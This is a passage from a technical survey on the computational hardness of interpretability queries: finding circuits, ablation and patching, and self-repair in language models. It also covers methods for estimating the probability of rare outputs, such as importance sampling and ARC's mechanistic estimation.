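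The same correspondence holds for any record. If a clique of k people exists, its k person neurons and k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons, together with the input and output, form a sufficient circuit of exactly the permitted size. Conversely, a sufficient circuit must contain at least k(k − 1)/2 active pair neurons. Fewer than k people cannot form that many pairs, so the circuit must contain at least k person neurons. With the input and output, these minimums add up to the size limit, so the circuit has exactly k people and k(k − 1)/2 acquainted pairs among them. This is possible only if they all know one another.

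We could use a fast program for finding circuits, if one existed, to find cliques. To look for ten mutual acquaintances among 1,000 people, we would write out the network, which has at most 500,502 neurons, and run the program with a limit of 45 + 10 + 2 = 57 neurons. If it returned a circuit, the ten person neurons would identify the members of the clique. If it reported that no circuit existed, there would be no clique. Writing out the network takes a computer very little time, so the whole search would be fast, and a fast way to find cliques would make every problem in NP easy.

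The last row of the table shows a circuit that is minimal but not minimum. It needs all three of its pairs and all four of its people, but it has nine neurons where eight are enough. This network has ten minimal circuits, one for each choice of three pairs, and only two of them are minimum. The gap grows with k. For k = 10, a minimal circuit could contain 45 pairs that have nobody in common, giving it 137 neurons instead of 57.

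The network outputs 1 when its input is 1 and 0 when its input is 0, which two forward passes are enough to show. The MD5 network in the previous section was difficult because nobody could search its inputs. This network has only two possible inputs, so the whole difficulty lies in choosing the neurons.

### One input or every input

The local query, which covers a single prompt, is NP-complete. If a researcher wants the circuit to work on 1,000 prompts, checking a candidate takes 1,000 forward passes instead of one, but the query is still in NP.

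An NP-complete problem can be translated efficiently into a logical formula, for instance with one true-or-false variable per neuron that records whether the circuit keeps it. Researchers can then run a SAT solver on the formula, which is a much more mature tool than any program for finding circuits. The solver may still not finish in a reasonable time. SAT-based search failed on the MD5 puzzle, whereas verifiers solved all the small 3-SAT networks in the 2025 competition.

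The global query is harder. Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Their proof reduces from a problem about formulas that are always true. Each formula consists of terms joined by "or", and each term joins three variables or their negations with "and". The problem is to decide whether some k of the terms are enough to keep the formula always true. In a simpler example with one variable per term, "A or not A or B" is still always true if we drop B.

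The proof turns a formula with V variables and T terms into a network of 3V + 2T + 2 neurons. The network outputs 1 on every input, so its behaviour is even simpler to describe than the last network's. Each variable has an input neuron, a neuron that copies its value and a neuron that negates it. Each term has two neurons. No term can be active without a signal from one further neuron, and that signal is absent on some inputs if any copying or negating neuron is missing. Every globally sufficient circuit must therefore keep all the neurons for the variables, and can differ only in which terms it keeps. A circuit of 3V + 2k + 2 neurons that matches the network on every input exists exactly when k of the terms are enough to keep the output at 1.

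In practice, the difference is that checking a candidate circuit globally requires showing that no input makes it disagree with the network. This is a search like those in the previous section, and a verifier may run for hours without finishing it. A program that looks for the smallest globally sufficient circuit may have to repeat this search for a huge number of candidates. The program also cannot efficiently translate the whole query into a single SAT problem, unless a widely held conjecture about these complexity classes is false.

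### Restrictions that leave the query hard

The local and global queries for finding circuits are both NP-hard, even in shallow networks with simple weights. The same proof works for both. It uses the clique network, which has four layers, one input neuron and one output neuron, and a weight of 0 or 1 on every connection.

If we limit the circuit to a fixed size, we can try every circuit in polynomial time, but with a limit of 50 neurons this takes about n⁵⁰ passes for a network of n neurons. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the query is W[1]-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that keeps the exponent of n fixed as the size limit grows. Their result still holds when the network's depth, largest weight and bias, and numbers of inputs and outputs, and the circuit's depth, width and size, are all small. In the clique network, each of these is constant or depends only on k.

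That list doesn't include the total number of neurons. If this number is small, we can test every circuit. Limiting both the depth and the width also works, since this limits the total. If we limit only the depth, the width can still grow, as it does in the clique network when the record contains more people.

These results all describe the worst case for MLPs. Adolfi and colleagues argue that they also matter for language models, because transformers contain MLPs, which some researchers search neuron by neuron.

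### Settling for nearly the smallest circuit

A researcher may not need the exact minimum. If the smallest circuit has 200 neurons, one with 210 would probably serve as well. Adolfi and colleagues consider five kinds of guarantee that a fast algorithm might offer, and conclude that none is available for either the local or the global version of this query.

| Kind of guarantee | What it would give a researcher |
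|---|---|
| Additive | A circuit that exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed number of neurons, however large the network |
| Multiplicative | A circuit within any chosen percentage of the minimum, at the price of more computation for a smaller percentage |
| Few errors | A fast answer that is correct for all but a small number of cases |
| Probably correct | A fast answer that is correct with high probability in every case |
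| Probably fast | An answer that is always correct and arrives quickly with high probability |

The multiplicative result comes from another problem about acquaintances, VERTEX COVER, where the aim is to find the smallest group of people that includes at least one member of every acquainted pair. The corresponding network has one neuron for each person and two for each acquainted pair. A sufficient circuit must keep all the pair neurons and the person neuron for at least one member of each pair. If nobody has more than a fixed number of acquaintances, a nearly smallest circuit gives a nearly smallest group. Complexity theorists already knew that no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest group unless P = NP, so no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest circuit either.

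This proof requires every neuron in a circuit to receive a connection from another neuron in the circuit, a condition missing from the formal definition of a circuit. Without it, a circuit could omit all the person neurons and still give the right output, because they all output zero on the input that the proof uses. Adolfi and colleagues do describe sufficient circuits as "connected end-to-end", and the proof works when this condition is added. The clique proof works without it.

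The multiplicative result rules out algorithms that can get as close to the minimum as the user likes, but not one that always stays within some fixed factor of it. A researcher with a circuit guaranteed to be at most twice the minimum size would know a good deal about how compact an explanation can be.

An additive guarantee would contradict the multiplicative result. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always found a circuit with at most 20 neurons more than the minimum. If the minimum were 2,000 or more, that circuit would be within 1% of it. If the minimum were smaller, we could find it by trying every circuit of up to 2,000 neurons, which takes polynomial time, though it is infeasible in practice. Together, the two methods would always get within 1%, and a different cutoff would do the same for any other percentage.

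The three probabilistic results matter for programs that make random choices or restart from random points. Adolfi and colleagues only sketch the proof, which relies on further conjectures about complexity classes. The "few errors" result concerns the number of failures rather than their share, so it does not rule out an algorithm that fails on one network in a million. Such an algorithm might still fail on a very large number of networks of a given size.

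### Counting circuits

Search programs without guarantees may still succeed if there are many sufficient circuits. In the example with Ann and her friends, 2 of the 84 possible choices of six middle neurons are sufficient, so a program that guesses at random would need about 42 attempts on average. Adolfi and colleagues examined whether a researcher could find out in advance how many such circuits there are.

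Counting the local circuits of at most u neurons is #P-complete. The proof again uses the clique network, where each clique of size k corresponds to exactly one circuit of the permitted size, and counting cliques is #P-complete. Counting global circuits is #P-hard. Restricting the depth, the weights or the circuit size does not help here either. A fast algorithm for any of these counting problems could be used to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy quickly, including the global circuit query.

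These results apply to exact counts, but a researcher can estimate the share of sufficient circuits by testing a random sample. If 30 out of 1,000 random circuits are sufficient, the share is around 3%, and testing circuits at random is a workable way to find one. If none are, the share could be one in ten thousand or zero. The researcher most needs an estimate when sufficient circuits are rare, and sampling is least informative in that case.

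When many circuits produce a behaviour, it is easier to find one but harder to interpret the result. Adolfi and colleagues point out that each sufficient circuit is potentially a competing explanation of the same behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this the Rashomon effect and describes it as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery, because researchers can find several distinct circuits for one behaviour of a language model depending on how they carry out the analysis. Agreeing on a method would not always leave one answer, since the clique network contains two minimum circuits under a single definition. After finding one circuit, a researcher has no generally efficient way to learn how many others there are.

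### What remains open

The table lists Adolfi and colleagues' results on sufficient circuits. "Minimal" has the strict meaning given above. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal would make it insufficient. It may also contain many superfluous neurons.

| Query | Given inputs | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
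| Approximation of the minimum circuit | Ruled out in all five senses | Ruled out in all five senses |
| Minimal circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard, and no higher than the second level |
| Approximation of the smallest minimal circuit | Open | Open |
| Minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |
| Number of circuits of at most u neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
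| Number of minimal circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Some of the gaps seem easy to close. The smallest minimal circuit is the minimum circuit, so a good approximation of one would also be a good approximation of the other. The result in the second row rules this out. Any sufficient circuit of at most u neurons contains a minimal circuit of at most u neurons, so the yes-or-no versions of the problems in the first and third rows always have the same answer. The problem in the third row should therefore be complete for the second level as well.

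Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can solve the problem in the fifth row, finding a minimal circuit of any size. Such a circuit always exists, because we can start with the whole network and keep looking for smaller sufficient circuits inside it. If removing neurons never repaired a broken circuit, we could find one easily by going through the network once, removing each neuron in turn and putting it back if the output changed. For 1,000 neurons this would take 1,000 forward passes. This method works on the clique network, which has no negative weights. In networks like the "exclusive or" example, the effects of removals can cancel out, so removing any single neuron may break a circuit that still contains a smaller sufficient circuit.

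Adolfi and colleagues also leave open some questions about their other queries, such as how hard it is to find gnostic neurons that separate two concepts on every possible input. But finding neurons that separate them on a given set of inputs takes little computation.

### Circuits that pass their tests and fail elsewhere

Researchers normally test a circuit on a dataset, but a circuit can match the network on all of that data and still behave differently on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues call such cases "interpretability illusions", a term they take from Friedman and colleagues.

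Adolfi and colleagues combine two results to explain the illusions that experimenters have observed. The first is the separation between the local query, which is NP-complete, and the global query, which is higher in the polynomial hierarchy. The second is that the programs researchers use to find circuits run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard queries but are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits for the inputs on which they run. Such circuits can seem correct in a local test, while circuits that match the network on every input are out of reach. Adolfi and colleagues write in their overview that this explains the illusions, but in their detailed results they write that the separation "partly explains" them, which is easier to defend.

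The difficulty of the global query does not cause the illusions, because they can occur even when the query is easy. For the "exclusive or" network, the global query is easy to answer by hand. But the circuit with h₁ as its only middle neuron fails only on (1, 1), so a researcher whose dataset lacked that input would still be misled.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) reports a larger case, though it concerns the inputs of a trained handwritten-digit classifier rather than its neurons. The classifier receives each picture as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. Simas looked for the smallest set of blocks that determines the classifier's answer. On 510 pictures not used in training, 11 blocks were enough. Over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible pictures, 15 were necessary. The set of 11 leaves out the top-left block, but the classifier gives different labels to two pictures that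 differ only in that block.

Simas could settle the global question without running the classifier 4.3 billion times because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree covers a range of values for every block and carries one label, so a set of blocks can be checked for sufficiency by comparing the leaves two at a time. The set is insufficient if two leaves with different labels have overlapping ranges on every block in it, because two pictures can then match on those blocks and receive different labels. A tree with 200 leaves would need only 19,900 comparisons. The gap between 11 and 15 exists because 510 pictures contain fewer distinctions than 4.3 billion, not because of computational hardness.

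A limited dataset can also leave several answers equally good. Simas gives the example of a controller with two hazard sensors. If both sensors always give the same reading in the dataset, either one is enough to choose the right action. Once the readings can differ, the controller needs both, but no amount of computation on the original data would have revealed this.

Finding a small circuit can be hard even when there are no illusions, which are circuits that pass the local test but fail the global one. In the clique network, every circuit outputs 0 on the input 0, so any circuit that gives the right output on the input 1 is correct on every input. Finding a small circuit that does this is still NP-hard.

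The explanation is also weak because it compares two intractable queries. The second is harder than the first, which is NP-complete, but on the worst networks researchers would fail at both, so the extra difficulty cannot by itself explain why they succeed at the first and fail at the second. The difference in checking time is more relevant, since testing a given circuit on a dataset is fast but no known method of checking it on every input is fast for all networks. This helps explain why illusions can go unnoticed for a long time and why researchers cannot simply rule them out before publishing a circuit, but it does not predict which circuits will fail or how often.

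Researchers can expose many illusions without a global check. If a circuit works on one dataset but fails on another, running both the circuit and the network on the second dataset reveals the failure, and this takes no more computation per input than the first test. Complexity theory becomes relevant when somebody wants assurance about inputs that nobody has thought to test. Adolfi and colleagues ran no experiments, so they did not test whether illusions are more common in networks where the global query is harder.

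## Finding which neurons to change in order to change a behaviour

A sufficient circuit shows which neurons can produce a behaviour, but a researcher who wants to stop the behaviour needs to know which neurons to change. Testing any one set takes a single forward pass. Finding the right set requires searching through possible sets, and the obvious first step in that search can reveal nothing.

Suppose two neurons, a and b, both output 1 on some input, and a later neuron computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). The network shows the behaviour if the result is 1. Either neuron alone is enough to produce the behaviour, so the pair forms an OR gate.

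| Neurons ablated | a + b | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 |

If this gate is in a network of 1,000 neurons, ablating one neuron at a time does not distinguish a and b from neurons that do nothing. Testing every pair would find them. But if five neurons were each enough on its own, ablating fewer than all five would have no effect, and testing every group of five could take centuries, as the count in the first section showed.

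### Five queries about changes

Adolfi and colleagues define five queries of this kind. Each concerns a network, an input x and a limit k.

- **Ablation:** find at most k neurons whose ablation changes the output on x.
- **Clamping:** find at most k neurons that change the output on x when we fix them all at a given value r.
- **Patching:** find at most k neurons that, when they take their activations from another input y, make the network give its output for y while running on x. The query can require this for several inputs x at once.
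- **Necessity:** find at most k neurons such that every sufficient circuit contains at least one of them.
- **Robustness:** given a set H of neurons, decide whether the output on x survives the ablation of every group of up to k neurons from H.

Some extra rules exclude trivial answers. For example, nobody may clamp the output neurons.

In the OR gate, the pair {a, b} is a solution to the ablation query for k = 2, and there is no solution for k = 1. The pair is also a solution to the necessity query, because every sufficient circuit contains a or b, although neither neuron is in all of them. If H is {a, b}, the answer to the robustness query is "yes" for k = 1 and "no" for k = 2.

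A necessary set gives more control than an ablation set. Once we ablate a necessary set, no further ablation can restore the original output, because no sufficient circuit is left. With an ablation set, further ablation may restore it. In the "exclusive or" network, ablating h₂ changed the output on (1, 1), but ablating h₁ as well changed it back.

| Query | Given inputs | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
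| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard, and no higher than the second level |
| Clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard, and no higher than the second level |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, and no higher than the second level |
| Necessity | NP-hard, and no higher than the second level | NP-hard, and no higher than the second level |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, and no higher than the second level |
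| Quasi-minimal patching | Polynomial time | Open |

The first three local queries belong to NP because a few forward passes can check a proposed set, so researchers can use a SAT solver to answer them. Checking a necessary set is harder because it requires showing that every sufficient circuit includes at least one neuron from the set. If H contains every neuron, the answer to the robustness query is "no" exactly when some set of at most k neurons answers the ablation query.

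The main text of the paper calls the global ablation and clamping queries NP-complete too, but the proofs support only the weaker entries in the table. The global queries also require one set of neurons to change the output on every possible input, so a set that disabled only a dangerous behaviour would not qualify.

It is easier to check whether a set of neurons changes the output on at least one input, because the set and that input together prove a "yes". The same kind of evidence proves a "no" for global robustness, so the global robustness query is in coNP, which is below the upper bound given in the table.

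### Why a nearly smallest change is also hard to find

The hardness proofs for ablation and clamping start from CLIQUE, like the one for sufficient circuits. The proof for patching starts from DOMINATING SET, another problem about acquaintances, where the aim is to find the smallest group such that everyone is either in the group or knows somebody in it.

The corresponding network has two neurons for each person. The first copies one input, and the second is active only if the first neurons of that person and all their acquaintances are active. The output is 1 only if all the second neurons are inactive, so it is 0 when every input is 1, and 1 when every input is 0. When every input is 1, patching a person's first neuron with its value from the case where every input is 0 switches off the second neurons of that person and everyone they know.

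In the earlier example of Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, every pair is acquainted except Cara and Dan. Patching Ann's copying neuron changes the output because she knows everyone, but patching Cara's does not, because Dan's second neuron stays active. The smallest successful patch always has as many neurons as the smallest dominating group has people.

Adolfi and colleagues use this correspondence to show that, under standard conjectures, no fast algorithm for ablation, clamping, patching or necessity can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest size, even a factor of a hundred. The proofs for sufficient circuits did not rule out such an algorithm.

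Quasi-minimal patching drops the requirement that the set of patched neurons be small. We put the neurons in any order and patch the first half. If the output changes to the one for y, we try a smaller share, and otherwise a larger one. Patching no neurons fails and patching all of them succeeds, so at some point in the order, adding one more neuron turns failure into success. Halving the range each time finds such a neuron in a network of 1,000 after about ten tests. The method returns that neuron and all those before it, which could be 600 neurons when two would have been enough. A change that large may well disturb other behaviours.

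### Testing a short list of neurons

The robustness query is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of H, so it is feasible for a short list of neurons. The figures in the table are for an assumed speed of 1,000 forward passes a second.

| Neurons in H | Groups to test | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | All | about 10⁹ | 12 days |
| 40 | All | about 10¹² | 35 years |
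| 60 | All | about 10¹⁸ | 37 million years |
| 60 | Up to three neurons | 36,050 | 36 seconds |

A researcher can therefore take 20 neurons selected by a less computationally demanding method and learn exactly which combinations of them matter on a given input. The result covers only those 20. If H contains a but not b, the output stays the same in every test, and nothing in the results points to b.

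For the global version, the proof also requires the number of inputs to be small. With 20 neurons and 20 binary inputs, there are about 10¹² combinations of a group and an input, and checking them all would take 35 years. The paper's main text says that a small H is enough in the global case too, but its results table lists that as an open problem.

### Compensation in language models

Experiments on transformers have produced results similar to those for the OR gate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when experimenters ablated one attention layer in a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function.

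*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports measurements on individual attention heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of text. The experimenters replaced each head's output with its output on other text, then compared the drop in the correct next token's score with the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 2 points and the score drops by only 1.2, other parts of the network have made up 0.8. This happened for many heads in later layers, but the repair was imperfect.

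Repair also occurs when several heads fail together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports 0.97 points of repair when ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated. Increased contributions from other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51 of those points. The paper also reports repair in a smaller model when the heads' weights were stored at very low precision instead of the heads being ablated, so repair is not just a side effect of setting activations to zero.

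*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help produce the correct name, and earlier work had identified eight backup heads. In the intact model, the correct name scores 2.57 points more than the wrong one. Ablating the three main heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

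Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant unit in every measurement of that unit in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect of ablation grows when the main heads are gone. For the 141 remaining heads, this takes 284 evaluations, including two shared reference runs. Testing every group of eleven heads would take about 9 × 10¹⁵ evaluations.

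When Gong and colleagues removed the right three heads, a real backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other trios that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance.

The method is fast because the researcher supplies the main heads, so it does not have to find them. The resulting set is not guaranteed to be the smallest that would break the behaviour. If the backups had backups of their own, the researcher would have to repeat the procedure with a larger set removed.

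### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some units always push against an earlier unit, in proportion to its signal. In their account, when an experimenter removes the earlier unit, this opposition disappears too, so the output falls by less than expected even though no backup unit has switched on.

A made-up example shows why ordinary ablations cannot settle the matter. Suppose unit P normally adds 3 points to the correct answer's score, and a later unit Q is either a counterweight or a switch.

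| P's contribution | Q's contribution as a counterweight | Q's contribution as a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (normal) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 (ablated) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −3 (reversed) | 3 | 1.5 |

Under both accounts, Q adds nothing when P is intact and 1.5 when P is ablated, so ablating P, Q or both gives the same results. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter has to set P to intermediate or reversed values.

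Ahmad and colleagues did this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. They varied the signal of the one or two most important neurons from normal (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured the contribution E of later units. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

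Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the earlier signal is neutral, and γ is negative if the unit opposes that signal. In the example, own is 1.5 and γ is −1.5. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 opposed the earlier signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

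These proportions do not describe the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They also acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit just as well as a line. In the GPT-2 small circuit that Gong and colleagues studied, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all seven of them counterweights, so some heads may still be real switches.

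The distinction affects how much computation a search takes. If compensation is linear, a few measurements are enough to predict how a unit will respond to any change in the earlier signal within the tested range. The weights alone also give some indication of the response's strength. In all four models, a unit tended to respond more strongly the more closely the weights it reads through matched the direction the earlier neuron writes in. Finding out whether the unit will oppose or reinforce the earlier neuron still takes an experiment.

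### Telling AND from OR

Patching activations in one direction reveals an OR gate that patching in the other direction misses. Both directions use a normal ("clean") prompt that produces a behaviour and a slightly altered ("corrupted") prompt that does not. Noising patches corrupted activations into the clean run, and denoising patches clean activations into the corrupted run. The table shows what happens when we patch one of two neurons.

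| How the neurons combine | Noising one neuron | Denoising one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| AND: both needed | Behaviour stops | No effect |
| OR: either enough | No effect | Behaviour returns |
| ADDER: effects add up | Behaviour weakens | Behaviour partly returns |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. They ran three existing circuit-finding methods with both kinds of patching and labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed one or two connections into the same unit and measured the change in the model's output, repeating this 30 times per unit. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two ADDER connections did much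 more damage than removing one.

The methods need little extra computation, because they run two kinds of test on each connection instead of testing combinations. On three language tasks, removing circuits found with both kinds of patching damaged the model's performance more than removing circuits of the same size found with noising alone. A researcher who wants to disable a behaviour needs a circuit that contains both sides of an OR gate, because removing only one side leaves the other working.

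The labels are less reliable as a description of the model. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections, so Chen and colleagues made the two circuits about equal in size. One circuit-finding method found similar numbers of all three types, while another found far more ADDER connections. The scheme also has no category for "exclusive or", in which a second active neuron cancels the effect of the first.

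### Whether locating a behaviour helps to change it

Adolfi and colleagues cite two studies that cast doubt on the link between finding where a model stores a fact (localisation) and knowing where to edit it. Hase and colleagues (2023) compared localisation by causal tests with the editing of facts in language models and reported "surprising differences". Wang and Veitch examined the converse in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), namely whether a successful edit shows that the researcher had found the right place.

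The OR gate shows how both inferences can fail. Editing only a does not change the behaviour, even though a is one of its sources. Raising the output neuron's threshold could stop the behaviour, but this would not show that the output neuron had been its source.

Changing the right neurons may still not be enough to change a behaviour. In the true-or-false experiments, Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two neurons per model that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. In Llama-3-8B, it was a single neuron out of hundreds of thousands. When they gave it the activation it would have had for the opposite answer, the combined margin in favour of the correct answers fell from 7.78 to 3.67, so the model still favoured the correct answers on average.

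*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes a more practical test, comparing three ways of using human corrections to reduce the failures of AI agents, all on a Qwen model. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on the corrections, with 15 million adjustable weights. The second was the same training restricted to layers 24 to 31, which causal tests had picked out, with 3.3 million. The third was steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and alters activations while the model runs, here only when a detector triggered it.

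| Approach | Adjustable weights | Remaining burden (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15 million | 0.205 |
| Fine-tuning of the located layers | 3.3 million | 0.225 |
| Steering | None | 0.385 |

Fine-tuning only the located layers achieved nearly the same improvement while changing about a fifth of the weights, and it did less harm to the model's existing abilities. Localisation was therefore useful here but not needed to change the behaviour, and ordinary fine-tuning still took the least computation.

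The researchers also tried to predict when localised editing would outperform other methods in other families of models. One rule used the depth of the layers with the strongest causal effect, and the other used how much the model's internal signal for the decision was mixed with its signal for style. They wrote down both predictions before the tests, and both failed. They had decided in advance not to fit a third rule, so the only tested way to know whether a localised edit will work on a new model is still to try it.

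## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

After changing a network to suppress a behaviour, a researcher will want to know how often the behaviour still occurs. This query consists of a network, a condition on its output, and a distribution giving the probability of each input. The answer is the probability that an input drawn from the distribution produces an output that meets the condition. A more general query is to find the network's average output. If the network outputs 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, its average output is the probability of the behaviour, so a method for finding averages answers both queries.

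If a network has n binary inputs and all combinations are equally likely, the probability is the number of inputs that trigger the behaviour divided by 2ⁿ. Computing it exactly therefore means counting. Take the 3-SAT formula that we turned into a network earlier:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

Each clause is false for two of the 16 possible inputs, and no input makes two clauses false. The other ten inputs satisfy the formula, so the network outputs 3 with probability 10/16, or 62.5%. Counting the solutions of 3-SAT formulas is #P-complete, so probably no fast algorithm can find such probabilities exactly for every network. Probably no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true probability either, because that estimate would distinguish zero from a tiny positive probability and so reveal whether the formula has a solution.

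### What sampling costs

The usual way to estimate a behaviour's probability is to run the network on random inputs and count how often the behaviour occurs. If its probability p is small, it occurs pN times in N runs on average, and the estimate's relative error is typically about 1/√(pN). We need about 1/p runs to expect one occurrence and about 100/p runs for an error of 10%. The times below again assume 1,000 forward passes a second.

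| Probability | Runs for one expected hit | Time | Runs for a 10% error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10³ | 1 second | 10⁵ | 100 seconds |
| One in a million | 10⁶ | 17 minutes | 10⁸ | 28 hours |
| One in a billion | 10⁹ | 12 days | 10¹¹ | 3 years |
| One in a trillion | 10¹² | 32 years | 10¹⁴ | 3,200 years |

The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so sampling is hard to improve on for common behaviours. But it may never find a rare one. A million runs without the behaviour show only, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below about three in a million. A system that answers a billion prompts could still produce it 3,000 times. Users may also send prompts from a different distribution than the one tested, and some will deliberately look for prompts that trigger the behaviour.

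### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether other methods could do better than ordinary sampling with the same number of runs. Each method had to estimate how often a model would give its highest score to a particular next token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or jumbled Spanish words. To get reference answers, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few to expect ordinary sampling to find even one input where the chosen token got the highest score.

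Two of their methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that favours the rare output and then corrects for the change. Suppose an input consists of six random digits and the output occurs only for 777777, which has a probability of one in a million. If we instead draw each digit so that 7 comes up half the time, one input in 64 produces the output. Each 7 is now five times as likely as before, so we count each of these inputs as (1/5)⁶ instead of 1. The estimate still averages one in a million, but it takes about 6,300 runs to get a 10% error, compared with 100 million for ordinary sampling.

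The difficulty is knowing which inputs to favour. Wu and Hilton used backpropagation to find tokens that raised the target's score. One of their two methods adjusted each position in the text separately. The other took a random walk through whole texts, so it could find tokens that raised the score only in combination.

Two other methods estimate the probability without searching for an input that triggers the behaviour. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the activations just before the output layer and splits each one into its component in the direction that most favours the target token and the remainder. It then assumes that the two parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. A simpler method fits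 a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The version of importance sampling that treated positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

The scoring complicates this ranking. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which the loss function could not handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference answers, which someone auditing a real model would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss function that accepts zeros. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often found no triggering input for the rarest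 tokens and returned zero, while QLD tended to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those in which the target's score comes closest to the top, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If one in ten activations passes at each of six thresholds, the estimate is one in a million, though each step only has to measure a one-in-ten event. The copies come from a distribution fitted to the activations, so the estimate can be badly off where the fit is poor. It was far too low for some of the hexadecimal targets.

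The best method depends on how heavily the loss penalises overestimates and underestimates. When it penalised them about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates much more, QLD did better than the new method because it mostly overestimated. An auditor worried about a catastrophic output might accept that bias. The reference answers for the rarest tokens are rough, since an output with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 2³² runs.

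These experiments concern single tokens and random text, and a developer could filter out a single unwanted token. In related work described by Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) study whole answers. They sample from a model steered towards unsafe answers and reweight the results to match the original model.

Importance sampling also fails whenever nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a hash function like MD5. We can still estimate the probability of a given output as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the hash as random. The same reasoning gives about 2⁻¹²⁸ for the MD5 network from the Jane Street puzzle. Both estimates rely on knowing how the network works, and no feasible number of runs could provide them.

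### Estimating from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to make estimates of this kind for any network. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes how ARC's researchers moved from language models to simpler networks that they could analyse mathematically. They call an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure and does not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

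The 3-SAT formula shows how this could work. Each of its three clauses is true with probability 7/8. If we know nothing else, we can treat the clauses as independent and estimate that all three are true with probability (7/8)³, or 67%. This estimate is too high because the clauses share variables, and the true figure is 62.5%. If we also learn that no two clauses can be false together, we can add their probabilities of being false and get the exact answer, 1 − 3/8 = 62.5%, without testing any inputs.

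Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of a rarer event, in which a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million runs are enough to see each condition roughly once, whereas seeing all three together would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

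The same post proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. It divides the network's input into a context c and a remainder x, and asks for the average output over all x when c is given. The conjecture states that for every network architecture there is an estimator such that, for every setting of the weights, there is an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights. Given the weights, the explanation, a context and a tolerance ε, the estimator meets three conditions:

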